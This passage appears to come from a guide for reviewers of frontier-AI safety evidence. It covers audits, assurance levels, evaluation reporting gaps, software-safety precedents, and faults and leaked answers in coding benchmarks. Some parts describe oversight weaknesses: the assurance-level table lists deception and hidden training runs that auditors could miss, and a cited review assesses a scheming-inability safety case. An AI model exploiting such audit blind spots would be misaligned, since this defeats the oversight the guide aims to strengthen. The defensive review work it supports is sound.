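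Appendix 3.5 adds a requirement for independent external evaluators, who must also follow the rest of Appendix 3. One of its two exceptions applies when the developer searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Appendix 3.5 gives no method for doing this, and records of the search show only that the search took place, so the reviewer should look for some effect on the decision, such as a wider safety margin or stronger safeguards.

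The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the developer must have no reason to expect materially greater risk. This comparison involves measurement, but the inability claim depends on what the developer knows about the older model. A reference model that was on the market before the chapter came out need not have gone through the Code's full assessment. The reviewer therefore has to check the older model's file, which may contain no test that meets 3.1.

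### Certificates, accreditation and ratings

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks an organisation uses to run its AI work. An auditor certifying a company against it examines procedure and may confirm that the company has a process for testing its models and follows it, but the certificate doesn't establish what any model can do. It covers the management system, so it can remain valid while the company replaces one model with a far more capable one.

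ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing and calibration laboratories, comes much closer to measurement. An accredited laboratory must validate the methods it develops by showing that they are fit for their intended use. It must also evaluate the uncertainty in its measurements and, where possible, monitor its performance against other laboratories. It can do this through proficiency testing, in which several laboratories test the same or similar samples and an organiser compares their results. In tests for dangerous capabilities, the samples could be models whose abilities are already known, which would act as positive controls.

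Accreditation covers only the activities listed in its scope, so a reviewer should check that the list includes the test in the file. The test's intended use also matters, because a developer could cite an accredited result from a virology quiz to support a claim about practical help for novices, even though the laboratory had validated the quiz only as a test of knowledge.

Published ratings of developers are further removed from the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the group's best commitment on every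 criterion would have scored 54%.

These scores describe what companies have promised in writing. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could score well for defining capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising outside audits even if it then chose an auditor without enough expertise. The scores also don't show whether a company keeps its promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

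The best commitments in the group on each criterion together score 75% for governance, which includes decision-making, oversight and audit, but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes thresholds and the indicators behind them. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while some methods for analysing frontier AI risk are still being developed. If so, a company could raise its overall rating considerably without getting better at measuring what its models can do.

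Other ratings examine testing more directly. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records what each company tested and how. Its entry for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 notes that the final safety evaluations used the released version and that there were no evaluations for chemical risk. Testing the released version is a procedural fact that makes the results more trustworthy. Knowing about the gap in chemical risk coverage is more useful to a reviewer than an overall grade.

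### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits of the same company can differ greatly in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. They range from a level at which auditors largely take the company's word to one at which they could detect a determined attempt to deceive them.

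| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can test | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard methods bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; differences between documents and practice; concealment |
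| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to the model's internals; safety cases, samples of logs and staff interviews | Whether a sample of the company's tests holds up when rerun; whether it reported only favourable results; whether the audited model is the deployed one | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, training data and relevant decisions | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampering in the hardware supply chain |
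| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading detection |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 with enough investment. A reviewer should therefore be sceptical of any claim to AAL-3 or AAL-4 in a current file.

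A higher level does not necessarily mean better evidence about capability. The paper gives a sample conclusion for each level, and only the one for AAL-1 is mainly about what a model can do. In that sample, the auditors found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the model could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. In the AAL-2 sample, the auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. The samples for AAL-3 and AAL-4 concern undisclosed training runs and compliance with restrictions on further training. These are claims about the company's conduct, which auditors can verify more easily as their access improves.

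The AAL-2 example shows how an auditor can examine results by rerunning the company's tests without examining whether those tests were valid. An AAL-1 auditor with a better test might learn more about the capability in three weeks. Brundage and colleagues anticipate this problem and want auditors to protect construct validity and choose their own measures and criteria instead of only checking the company's. The level alone does not show whether an auditor did this, so the reviewer has to check the audit report.

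### What evaluation reports leave out

Two proposed reporting standards can help a reviewer see what is missing from an evaluation report. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary of the circumstances of an evaluation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Audit Cards include more about the people involved than STREAM, which is nearly all about the test.

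| Standard | Mainly about people and procedure | Mainly about the test |
|---|---|---|
| Audit Cards | The auditors' expertise and background; how the developer chose and paid them; independent review | What the auditors evaluated and why; how they ran and scored the test; their access to the model, time and computing power |
| STREAM | Who graded the answers; how long staff had to interpret results before deployment; notable disagreements | The threat the test relates to; a sample question; the number of questions and the scoring; the model version; elicitation; uncertainty; a human or other comparison; results that would have changed the conclusion |

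Staufer and colleagues used their categories to score 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025. Twelve gave details of the auditors' expertise, but only three described their background. Seven specified the access or resources the auditors had, and three disclosed how the developer selected them, any conflicts of interest or the contract terms. None explained when the results would go out of date. On a scale from 0 to 2, the reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the auditors evaluated, 1.15 for how they did it and 0.75 for who they were. Developers who used impressive credentials to make up for weak tests would be expected to describe the auditors more fully than the tests, so these scores are some evidence that the practice was not widespread in public documents at the time.

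The reports still left out much of what readers need to judge a test's validity. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM, which they had helped to write, to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports available, yet seven of the criteria went unmet in all three. No report gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation or concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion. Without such conditions, a reader can't tell whether any score would have changed the conclusion.

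Missing details about a test can hide a real difference between models. OpenAI's report gave o3 and an earlier model, o1, the same score of 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's version may have been too easy to separate the models, and the testers' qualifications would not have alerted a reader to this.

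Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of one test than the model did. Even so, readers will see a model's score very differently if they know it matches experts than if they know only that it beat its predecessor.

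Three reports from 2025 can't show what developers disclose now, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. STREAM also doesn't yet cover studies that compare people working with and without a model, though these are often the most relevant evidence for claims about novices.

Audit Cards and STREAM both assess how well a report describes an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was. Under Audit Cards, a report can get full marks for its account of independent review by stating that there was none and explaining why. When Reed and colleagues applied STREAM, they gave credit for a detail withheld for security reasons if a third party had vouched for it, so a high STREAM score may depend partly on sign-offs. The reviewer should check whether the third party saw the test material and judged its quality, or only confirmed that it existed.

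EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, a project that collects information about AI evaluations, treats an empty field as a claim the developer has not made. Reviewers can do the same. For example, if a file doesn't describe the elicitation, they shouldn't assume it was thorough just because a respected team did the work.

### Audit laws and the White House accord

Governments have begun to promote outside audits of frontier developers, but some of these schemes do not require the auditor to examine test results. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and, as the Associated Press reported, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor of internal controls examines procedure, and might do that well without checking whether a capability test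 was valid. A developer that cites an audit under the accord should therefore supply the auditor's terms of engagement.

An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. Each body would have applied with its own auditing plan, which would have determined whether its auditors examined procedure, results or both. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct, which concern who performs an audit more than what the auditor must test. Legislators amended both bills, so a developer that refers to either should specify the version.

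Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), this applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, so a developer that cites an audit before then was not yet required to have one.

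Law firms describe the subject of these audits in different ways. Latham & Watkins call the requirement a "compliance audit", and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write that the auditor examines developers' compliance. DLA Piper (2026) refers to audits of AI models, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) refers to safety audits of frontier models. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. An auditor can check compliance with many rules from records alone, though a reader of the last three descriptions might expect the auditor to test the model.

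The depth of a compliance audit depends heavily on what the developer has promised. The Act requires large developers to publish a framework covering catastrophic-risk assessment, safeguards, internal governance and outside evaluations, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Suppose one developer's framework states that it will "assess biological risk before release". An auditor could confirm this from a dated report and a version number. If another developer promises to show, with positive controls, that its tests would detect a model above the threshold, the auditor has to examine measurements. Both developers could pass, but only the second audit would provide evidence about the validity of the tests.

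Developers therefore have some reason to keep their promises vague. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 frameworks they rated used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. An auditor would struggle to find that a company had broken a promise to pause "as appropriate". A reviewer who receives a clean compliance audit should check whether the framework specifically required the developer to use a valid test.

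## How well procedure and expert review have predicted quality

A clean audit is stronger evidence of quality if the things that pass such audits usually turn out to be sound. Engineers have checked this by looking for faults in aircraft and railway software written under strict standards, and OpenAI has done so by re-examining coding tests that experts had already approved.

### Why software standards turned to process

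Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to demonstrate the failure rate of flight-control software by testing. They considered software that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. If failures occur at a constant average rate, the average time to a failure is

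10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

Testers who run n copies of a system until they have seen r failures need, on average, r/n times the system's mean time to failure. If that mean is ten billion hours, the quickest test, which stops at the first failure, would take 1,141,550 years with one copy, 114,155 years with ten and 114 years with 10,000. These figures are optimistic, because a single failure gives a very uncertain estimate of the rate and testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system. Habli and colleagues also cite 114,155 years, but they were discussing a requirement of at most one failure in a billion hours, for which a test with one copy would take that long.

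Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could extrapolate from the faults they had already fixed. In one experimental program, the probability of failure on a given input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. The flight requirement, at ten inputs a second, allows about 3 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

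Testing is more practical for slow systems. If each test input took a tenth of a second, testers would need 16 days to check software that handles one input a month, but flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second. Separate teams could instead write several versions of the program, so that a failure in one need not matter. This achieves the required failure rate only if the versions seldom fail together, and Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish this for such rare failures.

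Standards bodies therefore tied the required reliability to how the work is done. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each corresponding to a range of failure rates for equipment in continuous use.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | About 11,000 to 114,000 years |
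| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | About 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | About 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | About 11 to 110 years |

Software developers follow a process whose rigour increases with the level, and do not have to demonstrate the failure rate by testing. The aircraft software standard DO-178B works similarly, with levels from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would not affect the flight.

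The "inductive gap" that Habli and colleagues describe between process and failure rate remains even when records show that the test reports and analyses are trustworthy. Someone still has to argue that those reports show the software performs its safety function reliably enough, and the standards do not include that argument. DO-178B states that developing software to a given level does not assign it a failure rate. A supplier who argues "We followed the Level A process, so this fails less than once in a billion hours" is therefore claiming more than the standard supports.

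### The search for evidence that higher levels are safer

The gap would matter less if software built to higher levels had a better record. McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?*, looked for evidence that risk varies with the level. According to Habli and colleagues, the evidence he found did not support the assumption that the processes for higher levels produce software with lower failure rates, though he accepted that his assessment was not conclusive.

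*Software Safety Arguments* gives three reasons why good data on software failures are hard to get: investigators struggle to detect software failures in accidents, companies treat failure data as commercially sensitive, and the required failure rates are so low that failures should hardly ever occur. McDermid's result may therefore reflect a shortage of data more than a failure of the standards.

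Counting faults in the code is one way around the shortage. German (2003), in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned*, reported on military aircraft software checked by static analysis, which examines code without running it. German worked for QinetiQ, which advised Britain's Ministry of Defence on certification. He found no discernible difference between Level A and Level B code, although Level A requires much more extensive testing. Both contained anomalies, including surprising amounts of code that could never run.

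Dewi Daniels, an engineer who did part of the analysis, disputes this finding, which would be strong evidence against relying on process if it were sound. *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats* (Daniels, 2014) identifies the aircraft as the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport, and dates the work to 1995. *Thorough Test Suite?* (Daniels, 2019), a later exchange, explains that schedule pressure forced the analysts to examine code before anyone had tested it, and that most of the software had not been through the full DO-178B process. Comparing Level A and Level B code at that stage cannot show whether the extra Level A testing works. Martyn, a correspondent in the same exchange who had believed the article, replied that it "certainly misled me".

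Praxis Critical Systems' *SPARK* differs from his account. It claims that analysts found significant safety-critical errors in C-130J code after its certification to Level A, and no statistically significant difference between the two levels. Praxis sold the SPARK programming language and its tools, so it had a commercial interest in showing that testing was not enough. Two firms shared the analysis, so the accounts might partly describe different halves of it. None of them gives error counts for the two levels, so readers cannot check the comparison.

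The comparison also relies on total defect counts, which are a poor measure of Level A's extra work because that work is meant to prevent catastrophic failures. The analysts counted every defect, including spelling mistakes in the documentation, and German puts the share with safety implications at about 1%. Even if the extra work halved the number of those defects, the total would fall by only about 0.5%.

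The C-130J case is therefore weak evidence on whether Level A procedures work, but it shows why measurements need procedural records. A dated log of how far each program had got through testing would have settled the dispute and let German's readers know from the start what his comparison could support.

Daniels thinks the data do support some conclusions about how people write software. The average program in Ada, a language designed to prevent certain errors, had fewer defects than the average program in C, and the one program in SPARK, a stricter form of Ada, had fewer still. German's figures are 4 anomalies per thousand lines for SPARK, 25 for Ada and between 26 and 167 for C. A single SPARK program is weak evidence, but it suggests that some working methods improve the product even if a level's label does not predict its quality.

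*Experience with static analysis* (Stroud, 2026) describes the kinds of issues that Adelard, a safety consultancy, finds when it runs static analysis on software already certified to a high integrity level. These issues show that certified software can still contain faults, but not how often those faults would cause a dangerous failure.

### The railway record

Railway signalling provides some of the best evidence for the standards. In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, Short (2019) added up the operating time of train-borne control units and four types of interlocking, the equipment that prevents signals from sending trains into conflict. All were built to SIL 4 or to the earlier good practice behind it. They had run for about 710 million equipment-hours with no known accident caused by an unsafe failure. To be cautious, Short calculated the rate as if there had been one accident, which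 gives 1.4 per billion equipment-hours.

SIL 4 limits unsafe failures, however, and most of these do not cause accidents. Short had almost no data on unsafe failures, so he used trains passing red signals in Britain as a guide. For every accident, there had been about 500 cases with the potential to cause one. Assuming 100 to 1,000 unsafe failures per accident, he estimated one unsafe failure every 1 to 10 million hours. That is within the range for SIL 2, two levels below the equipment's rating. He could not count the many other signalling units in service. Including them might have moved the estimate to the edge of SIL 4, but he calls this a conjecture and says the published data are insufficient.

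These figures are a cautious upper limit, so the equipment may well be safer. The clean accident record is reassuring about the industry's practices as a whole, which include a great deal of testing. It does not show how much the SIL 4 procedures contributed, because Short did not study equipment built to lower levels. AI developers who cite such industries as a precedent also lack those industries' decades of experience operating systems that change slowly.

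### The Nimrod safety case

A procedure can also fail despite independent advice, as the Nimrod safety case did. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces part of the summary of Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, German's employer, was the independent adviser.

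The review called the safety case the best opportunity to catch serious design flaws that had lain dormant for years. The safety case missed dangers including fire risks from a duct and from a modification for mid-air refuelling, although a contractor, its customer and an independent adviser had all taken part. All 14 people on board died when the aircraft caught fire in flight.

Part of the explanation was confidence in the aircraft's history. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was evidence of safety, but it could not rule out a rare fire, and it gave the people responsible a reason not to look for fire risks.

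An inquiry into a crash starts from a known failure, so a reviewer can't use the Nimrod case to estimate how often safety cases miss something important. Haddon-Cave did find problems, such as excessive length, in a significant proportion of the ministry's other safety cases.

### What three expert reviews let through

AI coding benchmarks provide a clearer check on expert review, because OpenAI published both the original review of one widely used benchmark, SWE-bench, and a later audit. SWE-bench takes its problems from real issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue description and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that resolves the issue. Hidden tests then check that the change works and breaks nothing else.

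According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company was using SWE-bench to help decide whether a model had reached the Medium level for autonomy under its safety framework at the time. It wanted a better version of the benchmark because some of the problems were unfair. In one, the hidden tests required a warning message with exact wording that the developers had settled on in a discussion the model could not see, so a model could fix the reported fault and still fail.

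The review was stricter than most procedures an assurance file is likely to describe. OpenAI recruited 93 software developers, who had to pass a test based on 50 problems that its own engineers had labelled. It had three of them separately examine each of 1,699 problems, judging whether the description was clear enough and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. They rated the severity of any fault from 0 to 3. OpenAI removed every problem that at least one of them rated 2 or 3, which eliminated 68.3% of the problems. It chose 500 of the remainder and called the result SWE-bench Verified.

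The review improved the test. OpenAI's GPT-4o model scored 33.2% on the new version, up from 16% on the original. Some of the increase came from a larger share of easy problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as expected if the reviewers had removed impossible problems and not just hard ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports faults that the reviewers had missed. The auditors examined 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found material faults in 59.4% of these problems, serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable model or person.

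The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a particular implementation. For example, one test tried to import a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for something the description did not require. One problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests covered fixes for three.

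The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited. OpenAI picked them because a strong model had trouble with them, so impossible problems are bound to be overrepresented. The audit identified about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the full set of 500. The true share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362, but o3 solved those consistently, so they are unlikely to be impossible.

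These numbers allow a rough estimate of how well the original review worked. The reviewers kept about 540 of the 1,699 problems and discarded about 1,160. If 16.4% of the problems they kept were faulty, they let through about 90 faulty problems. If everything they discarded was faulty, they missed about 7% of the faulty problems. OpenAI thought the review was probably overzealous, and if only half of the discarded problems were faulty, the reviewers missed about 13%.

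Either figure is far better than that of the panel in the earlier worked calculation, which approved 60% of faulty tests. Yet about one in six approved problems was faulty, because so many of the problems submitted for review were faulty. A reader who knows only that three experts approved each problem would probably expect fewer faulty ones. The approval is much more informative when reported with the share of problems the experts rejected.

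The estimate also shows why three reviewers' signatures may be weaker evidence of quality than they seem. A faulty problem survived only if all three reviewers missed the fault or considered it minor. If each reviewer independently missed 20% of faulty problems, fewer than 1% would have survived. Since 7% or more did, either individual reviewers missed around 40% or they tended to miss the same faults. Butler and Finelli likewise note that separately written programs may not fail independently.

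### Leaked answers and a second faulty test

The 2026 audit also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models for up to 15 turns and test what they had memorized. Given only a problem's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the correct fix, including the line numbers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced word for word a comment from the original code. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description did not, and correctly linked it to a later release of the software.

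OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It had checked SWE-bench Pro for leaked answers and found fewer and milder cases, but had not yet audited the tasks themselves in the same way.

Two separate reviews of a coding benchmark found many of the same broken tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. In one review, AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, which identified 200 as broken (27.4% of the full set). In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

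The two routes covered the same flagged tasks, but their counts differed by 49, so even a careful audit leaves some uncertainty about how bad a test is. Neither covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

A model can pass some broken tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. With the engineers' count of 249, it must have passed at least 105. Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. On others, a model may have guessed what an unreasonable test required or remembered the answer.

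### How faults in a test affect an inability claim

Whether a fault makes a model look weaker or stronger matters a great deal in an assurance file.

| Fault in the test | Usual effect on the score | Risk for an inability claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | Too low | False comfort |
| The description omits something the tests require | Too low | False comfort |
| The description points towards the wrong behaviour | Too low | False comfort |
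| Tests check too little of the requested work | Too high | False alarm |
| The model has seen the answers | Too high | False alarm |

Suppose a developer decides that a model scoring 75% on a hacking test would need stronger safeguards, but 30% of the tasks reject every correct solution. The highest score a model can get by solving tasks honestly is then 70%, and a model that can solve 90% of the sound tasks will score 63%. The developer will report that the model is below the threshold, with a complete log and a unanimous committee vote to support it.

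Leaked answers can hide the problem. If a weaker model had memorised the answers the broken tasks accept and could solve 47% of the sound tasks, it would also score 63%. The two models would get the same score despite having very different abilities. It is therefore unsafe to assume that errors in opposite directions cancel out.

When a developer claims that a model lacks an ability, leaked test answers are less dangerous than unfair tests, because leaks usually make the model look more capable and so lead to extra caution. If the model scores badly on a sound test even after seeing some of the answers, the case for inability is stronger. But a developer can also use known leaks to dismiss a high score as memorisation, and should then show that the score falls on new problems of the same kind. The risks are reversed when the claim is that a model has a desirable ability, such as spotting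 dangerous requests, because leaked answers can then make the model look safer than it is.

### The audits were expert procedures too

A defender of expert review could reasonably object that expert review also uncovered these faults. OpenAI's 2026 auditors used experienced engineers, written categories and second checks, much as the 2024 reviewers did. On this view, the remedy is more reviewers with better instructions.

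More reviewers probably did help, since the first review used three people per problem and the audit used at least six. But the auditors also had evidence from running the test. The 2024 reviewers had to read a test and imagine correct solutions it might reject, which was difficult because the code in front of them included one correct solution, which passed. A model's failed attempt can provide a correct solution that the test rejects. The fault is much easier to see when a working solution fails because it lacks a function called "get_annotation".

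The auditors also used the models' attempts to decide where to look. OpenAI selected the 138 problems based on the results of 64 runs per problem. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the automated filter examined the models' attempts and failure records, and the investigating agents could rerun the tests and inspect the surrounding code. This helped them distinguish truly incomplete descriptions from those a programmer could clarify by reading nearby files.

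OpenAI did not give comparable reviewers the same problems with and without the models' attempts, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the attempts and how much from extra people, time and experience. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers formed their first opinions from the task, its tests and the reference solution before they looked at any transcript, and they still found more broken tasks than the agents did, so expert reading seems to work well once someone has narrowed the search.

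The evidence on leaked answers is clearer. Even expert reviewers cannot tell from reading a problem whether a model has memorised it, because that depends on the model. In 2024, OpenAI warned that models trained on internet text were likely to have seen SWE-bench problems. It was right about the risk, but finding out which answers the models could repeat required questioning them.

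## Checking that a test measures the claimed capability

A test can have fair questions, correct answers and no leaks and still measure the wrong thing, as the virology quiz does when a developer uses it to support a claim about practical help in a laboratory. To find such a mismatch, a reviewer has to compare the test with the claim:

1. State the capability and the harm it would enable.
2. List what a person would have to do to cause that harm.
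3. Match each test task to the items on that list.
4. Ask what else could have produced the score.
5. Look for evidence that the score predicts performance outside the test.

It helps to start with the harm. A reviewer who starts with the tests in the file will tend to ask whether they are good tests. The developer's records may be enough to settle that question, but the reviewer may not notice that nobody ran a test relevant to the harm.

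### From the harm to the test tasks

Some thresholds are specific enough to test against. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI set out two conditions for its Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and meeting either is sufficient. A model meets the first if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them. It meets the second if it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

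With conditions this specific, a reviewer can see which tests are relevant. If the model fails puzzles on small practice programs, that can support a claim that it lacks the capability, because a model that can't break a practice program is unlikely to break a defended one. If it solves most of the puzzles, the developer needs tests on defended systems in which the model carries out the whole attack, from goal to completion, without an engineer's help.

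"Meaningful help to a novice" is much vaguer. The reviewer should rewrite it as a claim that a trial could disprove, such as "People with no laboratory training complete this work no more often with the model than with the internet alone."

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro explain that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they adopted their own definition: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also found no precise definition of "top human-level stealth" or "basic situational awareness", the two abilities the tests were supposed to measure.

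Once the claim is clear, the reviewer can list the steps the capability involves and match the test's tasks to them. The table does this for the invented file whose only test is a multiple-choice virology quiz.

| What the novice has to do | Does the quiz test it? | A task that would |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the biology | Yes | The quiz itself |
| Adapt a published method to the equipment available | Hardly | Experts grade plans that novices write with the model |
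| Do the work by hand | No | Novices work with a harmless organism in a real laboratory |
| Notice and correct a failed step | Partly, if some questions cover troubleshooting | Novices get a spoiled experiment and the model's advice |
| Keep the project going for weeks | No | A trial that lasts for weeks |

A developer claiming that its model can't help a novice complete a task doesn't always need to test every step. If the model can't help with a step that the novice must complete, and the novice can't get help with it elsewhere, failure on that step may be enough. The developer needs evidence for both conditions. For example, a model that knows little virology might be no help to a novice, or the novice might fill that gap with a textbook and still get useful help from the model on other steps.

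DeepMind's case takes this shortcut by arguing that the model lacks at least one of the two abilities. The reviewers doubted that a model would need both to cause severe harm. For example, a model that cannot work out its own circumstances might find them described in its prompt. If so, even a perfect test of situational awareness would not support the conclusion.

### What else could have produced the score

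A low score may reflect refusals instead of ignorance. OpenAI's biology model GPT-Rosalind-6 is an unusually clear example. It has the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) as GPT-6 Astra and differs only in which requests it answers and who can use it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026).

On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. The two have identical weights, so a difference in knowledge cannot explain the 15-point gap.

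OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to estimate the ability that safety training may be hiding. This raises Rosalind's score from just below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High capability on this test, which is 80%, to 85.0%. The adjusted score probably overstates the model's knowledge, because the model would have got some of the refused questions wrong, but overstating is the safer error when the claim is that a model lacks a capability.

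Differences in test conditions can also distort a comparison between models. On the day it released Rosalind, OpenAI lowered Astra's score on a biology test called World Class Bio from 61.6% to 59.2%. The original score came from a run with web search, while the models in the comparison had no web search.

A model may also score poorly because it has trouble with the answer format. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 21.1% required answers in a particular format, which is itself difficult for some models. It recommends testing the ability to follow the format separately and allowing retries.

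A reviewer can often learn why a model failed by reading a sample of its failed attempts. Failures caused by errors in biology support the claim that the model lacks the capability, but if it refused, put the answer in the wrong place or stopped after a software error, the failures are weak evidence about its knowledge of biology. A high score also needs checking, because the model may have memorised the answers or eliminated implausible options in a multiple-choice question.

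### Three kinds of validity evidence

Psychologists have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI developers, because nobody can observe a trait such as intelligence directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a model's capability the same way, as a theoretical quantity that researchers have to infer from scores. Evidence for this inference can come from the test's content, its agreement with other tests or how well it predicts real outcomes.

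*Content validity* is the degree to which the tasks represent all the important parts of the capability. The table above is a rough check of it. Subject experts are especially useful for this check because they know which steps are hard and which a layperson would forget to list.

Agreement with other tests has two parts. A test has *convergent validity* if its scores correlate with those of other tests of the same ability, and *discriminant validity* if they correlate less with tests of different abilities. A simple model of a test score expresses both ideas:

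score = λ × ability + everything else

Here λ is how strongly the score depends on the ability, and "everything else" includes luck and the answer format. If the scores and the ability are standardized and the "everything else" parts of two tests are uncorrelated, the correlation between the tests is the product of their λs. A virology quiz with a λ of 0.9 and a troubleshooting test with a λ of 0.8 would have a correlation of 0.72.

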